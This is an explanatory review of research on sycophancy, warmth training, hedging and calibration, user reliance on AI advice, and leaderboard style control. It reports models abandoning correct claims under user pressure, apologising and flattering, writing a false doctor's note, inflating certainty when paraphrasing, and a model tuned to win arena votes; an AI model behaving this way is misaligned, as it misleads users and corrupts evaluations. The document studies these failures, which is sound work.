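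Developers also want their models to be pleasant. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. But OpenAI acknowledged in its first account of the GPT-4o update that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

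### Training for warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether making a model warmer changes what it says as well as how it says it. They had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten to be warmer, with the aim of keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to produce replies like these. The training used examples rather than ratings, so nobody rewarded the models for agreeing with users or getting facts wrong.

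The warm models still made more mistakes when tested on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised the rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

| Test | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
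| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

The study's abstract gives a larger effect of 10 to 30 points, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) repeats that range. The range can't describe the average effect on the basic questions, because all four averages are below 10 points.

The increase was larger when the user gave the model a social reason to agree. When the user included a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

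To check whether the extra training would have damaged the models whatever its tone, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Shorter replies explained little of the difference in error rates.

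*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) still disputes the conclusion, arguing that a shift in the training data could have caused the decline and that a fair test needs a control trained on the same data without any particular tone. The cold models count against the simplest form of this objection, since they learned from the same conversations and mostly kept their accuracy. But a cold, direct style might improve accuracy, making warmth look worse by comparison. A neutral control would help separate the effect of warmth from that of coldness.

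If Ibrahim and colleagues are right, raters who reward only a warm manner could still make a model more deferential. People often soften the truth when they want to seem kind, and models learn from text that people wrote, so a model trained to imitate that kindness may also pick up some of the softening. The effect isn't inevitable. Simply instructing models to be warmer had weaker and less consistent effects, and Isley and colleagues kept verdicts almost unchanged by having the model write its answer first and then make it tactful.

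### Hedges that disappear in rewriting

Models can also make other people's claims sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, but the paraphrase dropped "possible" and attributed the finding to the disease.

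An LLM judge compared the certainty of each rewrite with that of the original. Between 12.5% and 75.3% of the rewrites changed the certainty, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often on scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on medical ones.

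Repeated paraphrasing raised the certainty of more sentences in the medical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Larger models were not reliably better. Telling the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but about 40% of rewrites of the scientific sentences still changed the certainty.

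People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so these percentages are approximate. In a check with 129 annotators, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The LLM judge matched the group's average opinion better than a typical annotator did.

Preference training is one possible cause of these changes in certainty. Belem and colleagues cite a comparison by Zhou and colleagues in which models began to favour expressions of certainty only after RLHF. But that comparison tested models on answering questions, not on rewriting text. The models may instead have learned this from science journalism, which often drops researchers' caveats. That could explain why most of them changed certainty more often when asked to write like a newspaper, but not why they also changed it when asked for a plain paraphrase.

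### How released models respond to pressure

Two studies from September 2026 examined how models behave when users disagree with them. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) put 60 models from 13 developers through nine conversations in which a user pushes for something over four messages. In one, a user who claims to teach maths insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In another, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take. Parikh decided in advance which position the model should keep, and six LLM coders labelled whether it did.

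Newer and more capable models gave way less often. The correlation between a model's capability score and how often it gave way was −0.64 in the first three conversations and −0.69 in the other six, where −1 would mean that a more capable model always gave way less. Parikh found the same pattern among models from the same developer. Perez and colleagues had earlier found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size, but Parikh's results suggest that larger models are not bound to be more deferential.

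Parikh can't tell whether capability or recency matters more, because the two are almost perfectly correlated. Developers may have started training against sycophancy, but he didn't examine how they trained their models.

Even the newest models often gave way in one scenario. A nursing student says they are dropping out in their last semester to run an online shop that made $2,000 last month, and asks the model to be happy for them. The models gave way in 83% of these conversations. GPT-6 Sol warned the user twice, then said it was happy for them and apologised for focusing on the risks. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave way both times they faced this user, and seven of them did not give way in any other scenario. Claude Opus 5.5 also gave way both times, although every earlier Anthropic model from the 4.5 generation on had held firm in every conversation.

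Whether this is a failure depends on the standard. Parikh wrote the conversations and the standards himself, without basing them on developers' policies or a survey of users. He counts an apology for a warning as giving way, though he accepts that a reasonable person might also apologize. In 87% of the cases where a model gave way to the student, it only took back its warning and didn't endorse the plan. The overall trend doesn't depend on including these cases, since the correlation was −0.67 in both sets of conversations when he counted only endorsements.

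The conversations about documents measure something closer to ordinary compliance with a bad request than to abandoning a position. When models wrote the false doctor's note, they did so in their first reply 94% of the time, before the user had applied much pressure.

Alnasser and colleagues studied how models respond to a single challenge. They asked 14 models 210 questions about subjects such as health, law and history, then objected to each answer in several ways, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". For each of the 32,340 replies, an LLM judge recorded separately whether the model kept its claim and how it treated the user.

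| Behaviour after a challenge | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Validated the user, for example with praise or an apology | 85% |
| Kept the original claim | 65% |
| Softened the claim | 18.4% |
| Dropped the claim | 15.1% |
| Replaced it with a different claim | 1.5% |

About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so most of the factual claims they dropped were probably true. When users ask for advice, softening a claim or suggesting they see a doctor may be sensible.

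Alnasser and colleagues, unlike Parikh, found that models in the more capable group did not consistently hold their positions better. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and the small, older DeepSeek 7B did so in 40%, but Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, did so in about 1.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which they placed in the more capable group, kept its claims far less often than average. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a moderate trend across 60 models could easily fail to show up among 14, and one objection is a different test from four rounds of pleading or contempt.

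Apologies were a poor guide to whether a model had changed its answer. A third of the replies contained one, and 59% of those kept the original claim. Models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. Alnasser and colleagues warn that a user may mistake such an apology for a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered, but they didn't ask users how they interpreted these replies.

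## Whether the preferred answer is the one people should trust

Preference judgments measure only whether people like an AI's answer. People can like an answer without trusting it, say they trust it without acting on it, and act on it when it is wrong. For example, a user with a faulty loop might enjoy hearing that the code is right (liking), call the chatbot reliable (stated trust) and leave the loop alone (reliance), which is a bad decision because the program then skips an item.

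Experiments that measure more than preference give little reason to trust an answer because people prefer it. People are poor at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and firm, detailed wording makes both more convincing. But hedging improves decisions only if the model hedges mainly where it is wrong, and its own uncertainty is sometimes a poor guide to where that is.

### Too much confidence, or confidence in the wrong answers

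Suppose an AI answers four questions and gets two right. Three people estimate how likely each answer is to be correct.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the two right answers | 92%, 88% | 52%, 48% | 95%, 93% |
| Confidence in the two wrong answers | 94%, 86% | 54%, 46% | 87%, 85% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy (50%) | +40 points | 0 points | +40 points |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

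Ana and Chloe are equally overconfident, since both are 90% sure on average of AI answers that are right half the time. But Chloe is always more confident in the right answers than the wrong ones, so if she could use only two, she would pick the correct two. Ben's confidence matches the AI's accuracy, yet he is no better than Ana at choosing between answers.

If an AI hedged every answer, Ana might end up like Ben. She would stop trusting it too much, but she still wouldn't know which answers to use.

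Ben has good calibration, while Chloe has good *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The bottom row of the table is the usual measure of discrimination, which researchers write as a number from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). For calibration they use a finer measure than the simple gap in the table, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. They sort the answers into bands by confidence and calculate

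calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × size of the gap between average confidence and accuracy)

A score of 0 is perfect.

### What people learn from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both measures to compare people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants read an AI's explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible responses. Participants never saw these probabilities.

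People who read ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, while the models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but this information was missing from their explanations.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may partly be because the researchers picked questions to get a spread of high and low model confidence. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% right, and participants had no particular reason to expect so many mistakes. The choice of questions less easily explains why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

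Other participants read explanations of three different lengths in which the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Their confidence in the answers fell with each step down in stated certainty. It rose with length, but long explanations didn't make participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Chatbot Arena voters often favour long replies, so they may trust some of the replies they prefer more than they should.

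In that experiment, the hedges were unrelated to the model's confidence, because every question appeared in every style. Steyvers and colleagues then used the same data to simulate a system whose wording matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings where "not sure" appeared on low-confidence answers and "sure" on high-confidence ones. People's calibration and discrimination both improved.

This is encouraging, but nobody in the study used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently meaningful. People who did might learn to pay more attention to hedges, or might start to ignore them. The instruction to sound unsure also affected the reasoning in the answers. One "not sure" version of a correct answer about two colliding carts gave an irrelevant reason for doubt, so participants may have reacted to the weak argument as well as the hedge.

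### Hedges that fall on the errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared perfectly placed hedges with ones a real system could produce. In the study's puzzle, a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI sees the pieces but not the target. If the person asks for the pink spiral piece and there are two, the AI may place the wrong one.

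In the study, 210 people viewed recorded moves by GPT-4.1 and were asked whether they would accept each one or step in. Each person saw one of five versions.

| Version | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
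| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with a view of the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

People who read the original messages accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. The AI often described its chosen piece vaguely in these messages, sometimes just repeating the ambiguous description from its instruction.

A precise description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making the AI sound less confident. Someone who asked for a pink piece can see the mistake when they read that the AI placed a blue one. A firm answer can therefore help people catch errors if it is specific enough to check. For example, "The loop skips the last item" gives the user something specific to check, unlike "Yes, your code is right."

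For the version with perfectly placed hedges, the researchers looked up which moves were wrong and hedged only those. Acceptance of the wrong moves fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%. Acceptance of correct moves, none of which were hedged, fell only from 79% to 74%, which is not a statistically significant drop. No real system has a list of its own mistakes, so this is roughly the best that hedging could do.

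The realistic version hedged a move whenever the model's stated beliefs about which piece was intended were spread over several candidates. These hedges made the AI sound much less sure but did not significantly affect which moves people accepted.

| Moves that the model's own uncertainty flagged | Accepted without the hedge | Accepted with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 29 wrong moves | 57% | 41% |
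| 13 correct moves | 87% | 49% |

With about 42 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Taken at face value, though, the hedges were a poor trade-off, because someone who judged all 42 flagged moves would accept about five fewer wrong ones with them but also about five fewer correct ones. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of hedge is stronger. The gap between people's acceptance of correct and wrong moves was 27 points smaller with the model's own hedges than with the perfectly placed ones, a statistically significant difference.

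The model's hedges failed because they were placed almost at random. About 69% of them fell on wrong moves, but random placement would have achieved 64%, the share of moves in the study that were wrong. Across a larger set of recorded moves, the model's stated beliefs separated right moves from wrong ones somewhat better than chance (0.65), but on the moves in the study they did no better than chance (0.5). The models' confidence on the exam and trivia questions was a much better guide to whether their answers were right, which may be why matching the wording to it helped there.

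Separate tests suggest why the signal is weak. When Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that looked like the intended one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. The models often settled on a wrong piece with nearly as much confidence as before, instead of dividing their confidence between the lookalikes. A model that hedges according to its uncertainty will not flag that kind of mistake.

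Even a well-placed hedge is useful only if the person has a better option than following the AI. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly relied more on an AI's recommendations when its confidence was high. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In the puzzle, by contrast, the person knew what the target looked like and could correct the AI.

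The participants were judging recordings, so their choices had no consequences. The AI was also wrong most of the time, so general suspicion was usually justified. If an AI were right 95% of the time and placed its hedges this poorly, almost all of the hedged answers would be correct.

### Whether hedging weakens an answer's influence

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans how likely factual claims were to be true and how far they agreed with opinions, both before and after reading an AI's response. The researchers varied whether the response was hedged (e.g. "It is not clear"), plain or emphatic (e.g. "undoubtedly"), and how many facts, statistics and citations it contained.

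| Wording | Average movement toward the AI's position (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 |
| Plain | 15.6 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 |

More detailed responses also changed beliefs more. Wu and colleagues' main finding was that detailed answers with "medium confidence" changed beliefs most, but "medium confidence" was their term for plain, firm wording with no hedges. The finding is therefore not evidence that mild hedging is persuasive, and the hedged answers had the least influence.

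The result complicates the idea that more confidence always persuades more. Plain answers were more likely than hedged ones to make people switch sides, but emphatic answers were not significantly more likely than hedged ones to do so. The researchers did not compare plain and emphatic answers directly, so the apparent advantage of plain answers over emphatic ones is tentative. It is consistent with the mild preference for plain statements that Zhou and colleagues found in raters' choices.

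On the factual claims, the AI was always right, and reading its responses raised participants' accuracy from 63.3% to 80.0%. Any hedge that led people to discount those responses therefore kept them from correct beliefs. Across both kinds of task, people moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of trials with a hedged response and 17.6% of trials with a plain one. Since the AI made no factual errors, the experiment couldn't show the benefit of hedging a wrong answer.

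Kim and colleagues ran one of the early experiments on this question in 2024, using first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." Later papers describing the experiment agree that people relied less on the AI when it hedged, but disagree about whether this helped. Wu and colleagues report that the hedges reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, while Poelitz and colleagues report that people's confidence and acceptance fell without any gain in accuracy. The experiment is therefore safer to cite as evidence that hedges reduce reliance than as evidence about whether they improve decisions.

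People can also prefer the answers that serve them best. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust and satisfaction and better performance than wording that conveyed too little or too much confidence. So although people prefer a confident falsehood to a bare "I don't know", they may still be happy with an answer that is hedged to suit the question.

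### Following an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn which assistants deserve trust by using them. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then got an assistant's advice on five of them. The first four pieces of advice gave the assistant a track record. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's answer.

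The third experiment was the hardest test for the assistant because the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. The table shows how many people switched to the wrong answer after talking with the assistant.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Participants learned the correct answer after each question | Participants got no feedback |
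|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned to discount the bad assistant when they received feedback. Without feedback, they followed it at least as often as the good one (48% versus 38%, a difference that is not statistically significant). The second experiment also gave no feedback and used questions that participants were unsure about. An assistant that had been right four times persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 89%.

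People often don't get this kind of feedback in real life. A user can run the repaired loop and see at once whether the last item appears, but someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may never find out whether it was good. Rechkemmer and Yin, as summarised by Poelitz and colleagues, similarly found that an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them.

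Participants' stated trust also didn't match their reliance. In the first experiment, participants with feedback rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, then followed it on 61% of the final questions. They had little confidence in their own answers to these questions, so they may have felt that they had little to lose. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people in the experiment would have switched by chance, and 61% is significantly higher than that.

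In the second experiment, people without feedback noticed some of the errors but didn't act on them. They rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but followed both about equally. A company that only surveyed these users might wrongly conclude that they were cautious enough.

People could detect falsehoods mainly when they already knew something about the question. In data pooled across the experiments, participants who were 90% sure of their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to be persuaded by a true claim than by a false one. For participants who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. People who consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer therefore have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

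Explanations made false answers more persuasive. On the final question of the third experiment, where the assistant was always wrong, conversations persuaded 42% of participants, while a one-line hint with no reasons persuaded 17%. The fourth experiment compared an LLM with human advisers, and participants ended up agreeing with the LLM 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the LLM identified it as an AI. Its messages were also about four times as long as the humans', so we can't tell whether participants trusted it more because it was an AI or found its arguments better.

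Flattery may have helped too. When the LLM flattered someone in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for features of the participant's opening message, such as whether it expressed disagreement. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. Acknowledging the other person's view, a central part of receptiveness, was associated with less persuasion, but that link disappeared when the researchers analysed all the conversation features together. The study therefore provides no evidence that tact makes false answers more convincing.

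Jones and colleagues told the models to argue as persuasively as possible and to use falsehoods where necessary, which ordinary assistants don't do. They also paid participants nothing extra for correct answers. They didn't vary how sure the assistant sounded, so it is unknown whether a few honest hedges would have protected the people who followed the assistant that was always wrong.

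## How to test for these preferences without confounding them

Most studies so far have changed several things about an answer at once, such as its wording and how much information it contained. A better experiment would change one property at a time and ask people to choose again after they learn whether the answer was right.

### An experiment for chatbots

Suppose each participant has to work out which item in a list a short program skips. The chatbot's first answer contradicts the participant's guess. The participant objects without giving a reason, then sees two versions of the chatbot's next reply side by side. The researchers prepare the chatbot's answers, so they decide whether its first answer is correct. The table shows the possibilities for a program whose loop skips the last item.

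| Chatbot's first answer | Participant's view | If the chatbot keeps its answer | If it gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| It skips the last item | It skips the first item | Right | Wrong |
| It skips the first item | It skips the last item | Wrong | Right |

Researchers can separate the effects of deference and correctness by using equal numbers of conversations in which the chatbot starts out right and in which the participant is right. If the chatbot always started out right, every reply that gave way would also be wrong, and the researchers couldn't tell whether people were reacting to the deference or the error. Suppose people choose the reply that gives way 80% of the time when the participant is right and 40% when the participant is wrong. The average is 60%, which is 10 points above the 50% expected if people had no preference for deference. Each figure is 20 points from that average,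 which is the preference for correct answers, assuming the two preferences simply add up.

Other pairs of replies reach the same conclusion and differ only in wording.

| Property | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "As written, the loop skips the very last item." | "I think the loop may skip the last item." |
| Displayed vulnerability | "This reply is about the code posted above." | "I get so anxious about letting people down." |

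The two sentences in each pair have the same number of words. The vulnerable sentence expresses a worry about people, not doubt about the code, because "I'm scared I've got this wrong" would also be a hedge. Using every combination of correctness, deference, hedging and vulnerability gives 16 versions of the reply, so the researchers can check, for example, whether people mind a hedge less when the answer is wrong.

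Length needs careful control because it often changes with other properties. In *PRISM-X* (2026), training models on individual users' preferences raised the models' sycophancy scores but also lengthened their replies by about 297 characters.

Before anyone rates the replies, people who don't know the purpose of the experiment should list the claims in each version and say which version sounds more confident, more deferential or more distressed. The researchers should then discard any rewrite that adds or drops a claim, or that changes a property it was meant to preserve. Editing a finished answer is safer than asking a model for an unsure one, because in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, asking for an unsure answer also changed the reasoning.

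The chatbot experiment needs many questions on several subjects, not just one programming puzzle, and participants must be able to check all the answers. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), which varied the features of infographics in a similar way, lists its single topic as a limit on how far its results generalise.

### Who chooses, and when

The person in the conversation first chooses between two replies. Onlookers then read the same conversation and choose between the same two, so differences in the replies can't explain a difference between the groups' choices.

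Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) once let people on Discord, a chat platform, vote on AI-generated videos that someone else had requested. It also published a ranking based only on the requesters' votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that this arrangement ended in March 2026, after the site limited voting to the person who wrote the prompt.

Participants then run the program, see which item is missing and choose again. Some participants should choose only after running the program, because people may repeat an earlier choice to be consistent. If people rate hedged answers lower because they sound incompetent, that gap should shrink once they know that a hedged answer was right. People who preferred a reply because it agreed with them may stop preferring it once they see that it left their program broken. The researchers should also record which answer participants acted on.

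The order of the two replies should be random. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that, with random order, any position bias affects an item's score less as the number of comparisons grows. Across 40 comparisons, though, the share in which an item comes first is still typically about 8 percentage points away from 50%. The analysis can correct for the remaining position bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of adverts in chatbot answers, does this by adding a term for presentation order to the Bradley-Terry formula, and it adds another for ties.

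### How many people it takes

Suppose 55% of choices favour the plain reply and 45% the hedged one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 783 independent choices

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.05 is the distance from an even split.

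Several choices by one person aren't independent. If each person makes m choices with a correlation of ρ between them, the researchers have to multiply the number of choices they would need under independence by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five choices each and a correlation of 0.3, they need 2.2 times as many choices.

| True preference | Independent choices needed | Choices needed at five per person | People needed |
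|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 194 | 427 | 86 |
| 55% to 45% | 783 | 1,723 | 345 |
| 52% to 48% | 4,904 | 10,789 | 2,158 |

Asking each person for more choices reduces the number of people needed, but only to a point. To detect a 55% preference, the experiment would still need 263 people if each made 20 choices, and at least 235 however many choices each person made.

Each participant could make 15 choices, five each on deference, hedging and vulnerability. Testing three preferences raises the risk of a chance finding, and a standard correction for this raises the required sample from 345 people to about 460. Detecting a 5-point difference between users and onlookers would take about 690 people in each group, even without that correction. All these numbers would be higher if there were ties or if choices about the same question were strongly similar.

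Joshi, Sharma and colleagues complain in *Sticks and Stones* that claims about how language models behave often rest on fewer than 50 observations per condition and on hypotheses not specified in advance. An experiment with 50 independent choices would reliably detect only a preference of about 69% to 31% or stronger, so it could easily miss most of the effects of wording in this field.

### Raters who contradict themselves

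A large sample doesn't help much if people have no settled preference to report. In their paper on unstable annotations, Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's abstract, this filtering also moved mean ratings by over 13 points. But in the detailed results, 13.19 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half that gap.

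The consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, so filtering out the inconsistent ones gave more weight to people with stricter views as well as removing random noise. The scale could partly explain why stricter annotators were more consistent, because someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering improves the reward models trained on the data.

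These were ratings of harmful requests, and choices between two wordings of a correct answer may be more or less stable. Repeating a few of the chatbot experiment's pairs later, with the order reversed, can show how stable those choices are. Researchers should report the results with and without people who often contradict themselves, since dropping them could change whose preferences are measured. Repeats can't reveal whether two people consistently mean different things by "better", so the question should be specific, such as "Which reply would you rather have received?"

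### How arenas adjust for style

Public arenas can't match answers in this way, because visitors compare whatever two models happen to write. They adjust for style afterwards instead. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γz)))

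z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The adjusted formula estimates γ, the effect of length, from the same votes as the models' scores. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, but A's answer has 600 tokens (words or parts of words) and B's has 200, so z is 0.5. If γ is also 0.5, A wins about 56% of such votes. The ordinary formula would give A a higher score, while the adjusted one attributes A's extra wins to length and scores the models equally.

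Length had by far the largest effect of the style features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method to adjust for length, headers, list items and bold text. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In August 2025, it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, it began adjusting for two biases in votes from ongoing chats, where users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies. Arena's changelog, which goes back to July 2025, lists no adjustment for hedging, deference or displayed vulnerability.

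In April 2025, Arena tried to adjust for tone in an analysis it called *sentiment control*. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort chatbots' replies into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting together, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

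Tone is harder to adjust for than length partly because it is harder to measure. A program can count tokens exactly, but a person or an LLM judge has to decide which reply hedges more, and pairwise judges can be biased towards firm wording. Suppose the hedged reply wins 40% of votes, but the judge mislabels which reply is hedged in a fifth of pairs. The hedged reply will then appear to win 44%. The adjustment would correct only about 6 points of the 10-point gap from an even split, so models that hedge often would still lose some of their score.

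The effect of tone also depends on the request. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena thinks this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. A statistical model with a single term for negativity would average these users' preferences with those of people who want help. Similarly, a hedge suits a question with little evidence behind it but not a question about a skipped item.

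Deference is the hardest trait to adjust for because it changes the content of the answer. If a model defers mostly when the user is wrong, adjusting for deference could also restore votes that the model deserved to lose for its errors. A judge may also label a tactful reply sycophantic even though the reply holds its position.

### Whether manner belongs in the score

One objection to adjusting for manner is that manner is part of quality. Clear structure makes an answer easier to use, and tact can make criticism easier to accept. If people prefer these traits for good reasons, adjusting for them discards real preferences.

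*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, found that style control lowered models' ratings almost exactly in line with how heavily they formatted their answers (a correlation of −0.98). This confirms that the adjustment works as designed, but the votes alone can't show whether it removed a bias or a real advantage. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge the same problem with length, since a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

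Some features are easier to classify as confounds than others. *MedArena* (2026), an arena for clinicians, includes citations among its style features, but a doctor may reasonably prefer an answer with sources to check. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they took the delay as a sign of more careful thought. The delay is a clearer confound than citations because almost nobody would want a leaderboard to reward delay itself.

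The best reply to the objection is to state what each score measures. An unadjusted ranking shows which models people choose, and an adjusted one estimates which they would choose if the style were the same. Both are useful, and publishing them side by side loses no information. The distinction matters because developers can build models to win votes. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick was a "customized model to optimize for human preference", which Arena said Meta should have made clearer.

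Adjusting ratings for style works well for low-status tone and displayed vulnerability, which a model can change without changing its advice. It works less well for hedging, because phrases like "I think" also help users judge how far to trust an answer. Adjusting for hedging would treat that useful warning as if it were only style, so a leaderboard should also report whether a model hedges mainly when it is wrong. Deference on factual questions should be measured in a test of correctness rather than adjusted for as style.

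### Correcting one bias and creating another

A leaderboard can publish two scores, but developers usually train a model on one combined reward. They may try to remove a known bias from that reward, for example by subtracting points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a correction can push the model towards a different bias.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, to maximise

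reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

At λ = 8, the strongest penalty tested, an answer loses 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge. The table compares models trained with that penalty to models trained with no penalty.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Discrimination between right and wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
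| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model's confidence rose and its accuracy on trivia fell. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that score and answer length would have concluded that the training worked. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

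Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedges, and that reward models already tend to score confident wording higher. The lower accuracy could have a separate cause, such as less room for reasoning. This experiment also used only one small model, with four training runs at each setting.

Length may be linked to deference too. Among 14,375 replies to Reddit users whom the forum had blamed, those that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjustment for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement, although in the training experiment the model did not give way to users significantly more often.

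Developers can't rule out this kind of substitution by checking the corrected reward on a fixed set of existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can give identical results whether the correction succeeded, shifted the bias or made the model worse, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in what the model writes after training. They reviewed 30 published studies of bias correction, and none reported enough to show that the correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it.

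They recommend testing each correction on at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. Developers who added a bonus for hedging to offset raters' dislike of it would need the same checks. Because a model could earn the bonus by hedging everything, they would also need to check that the new hedges appeared mainly in wrong answers.
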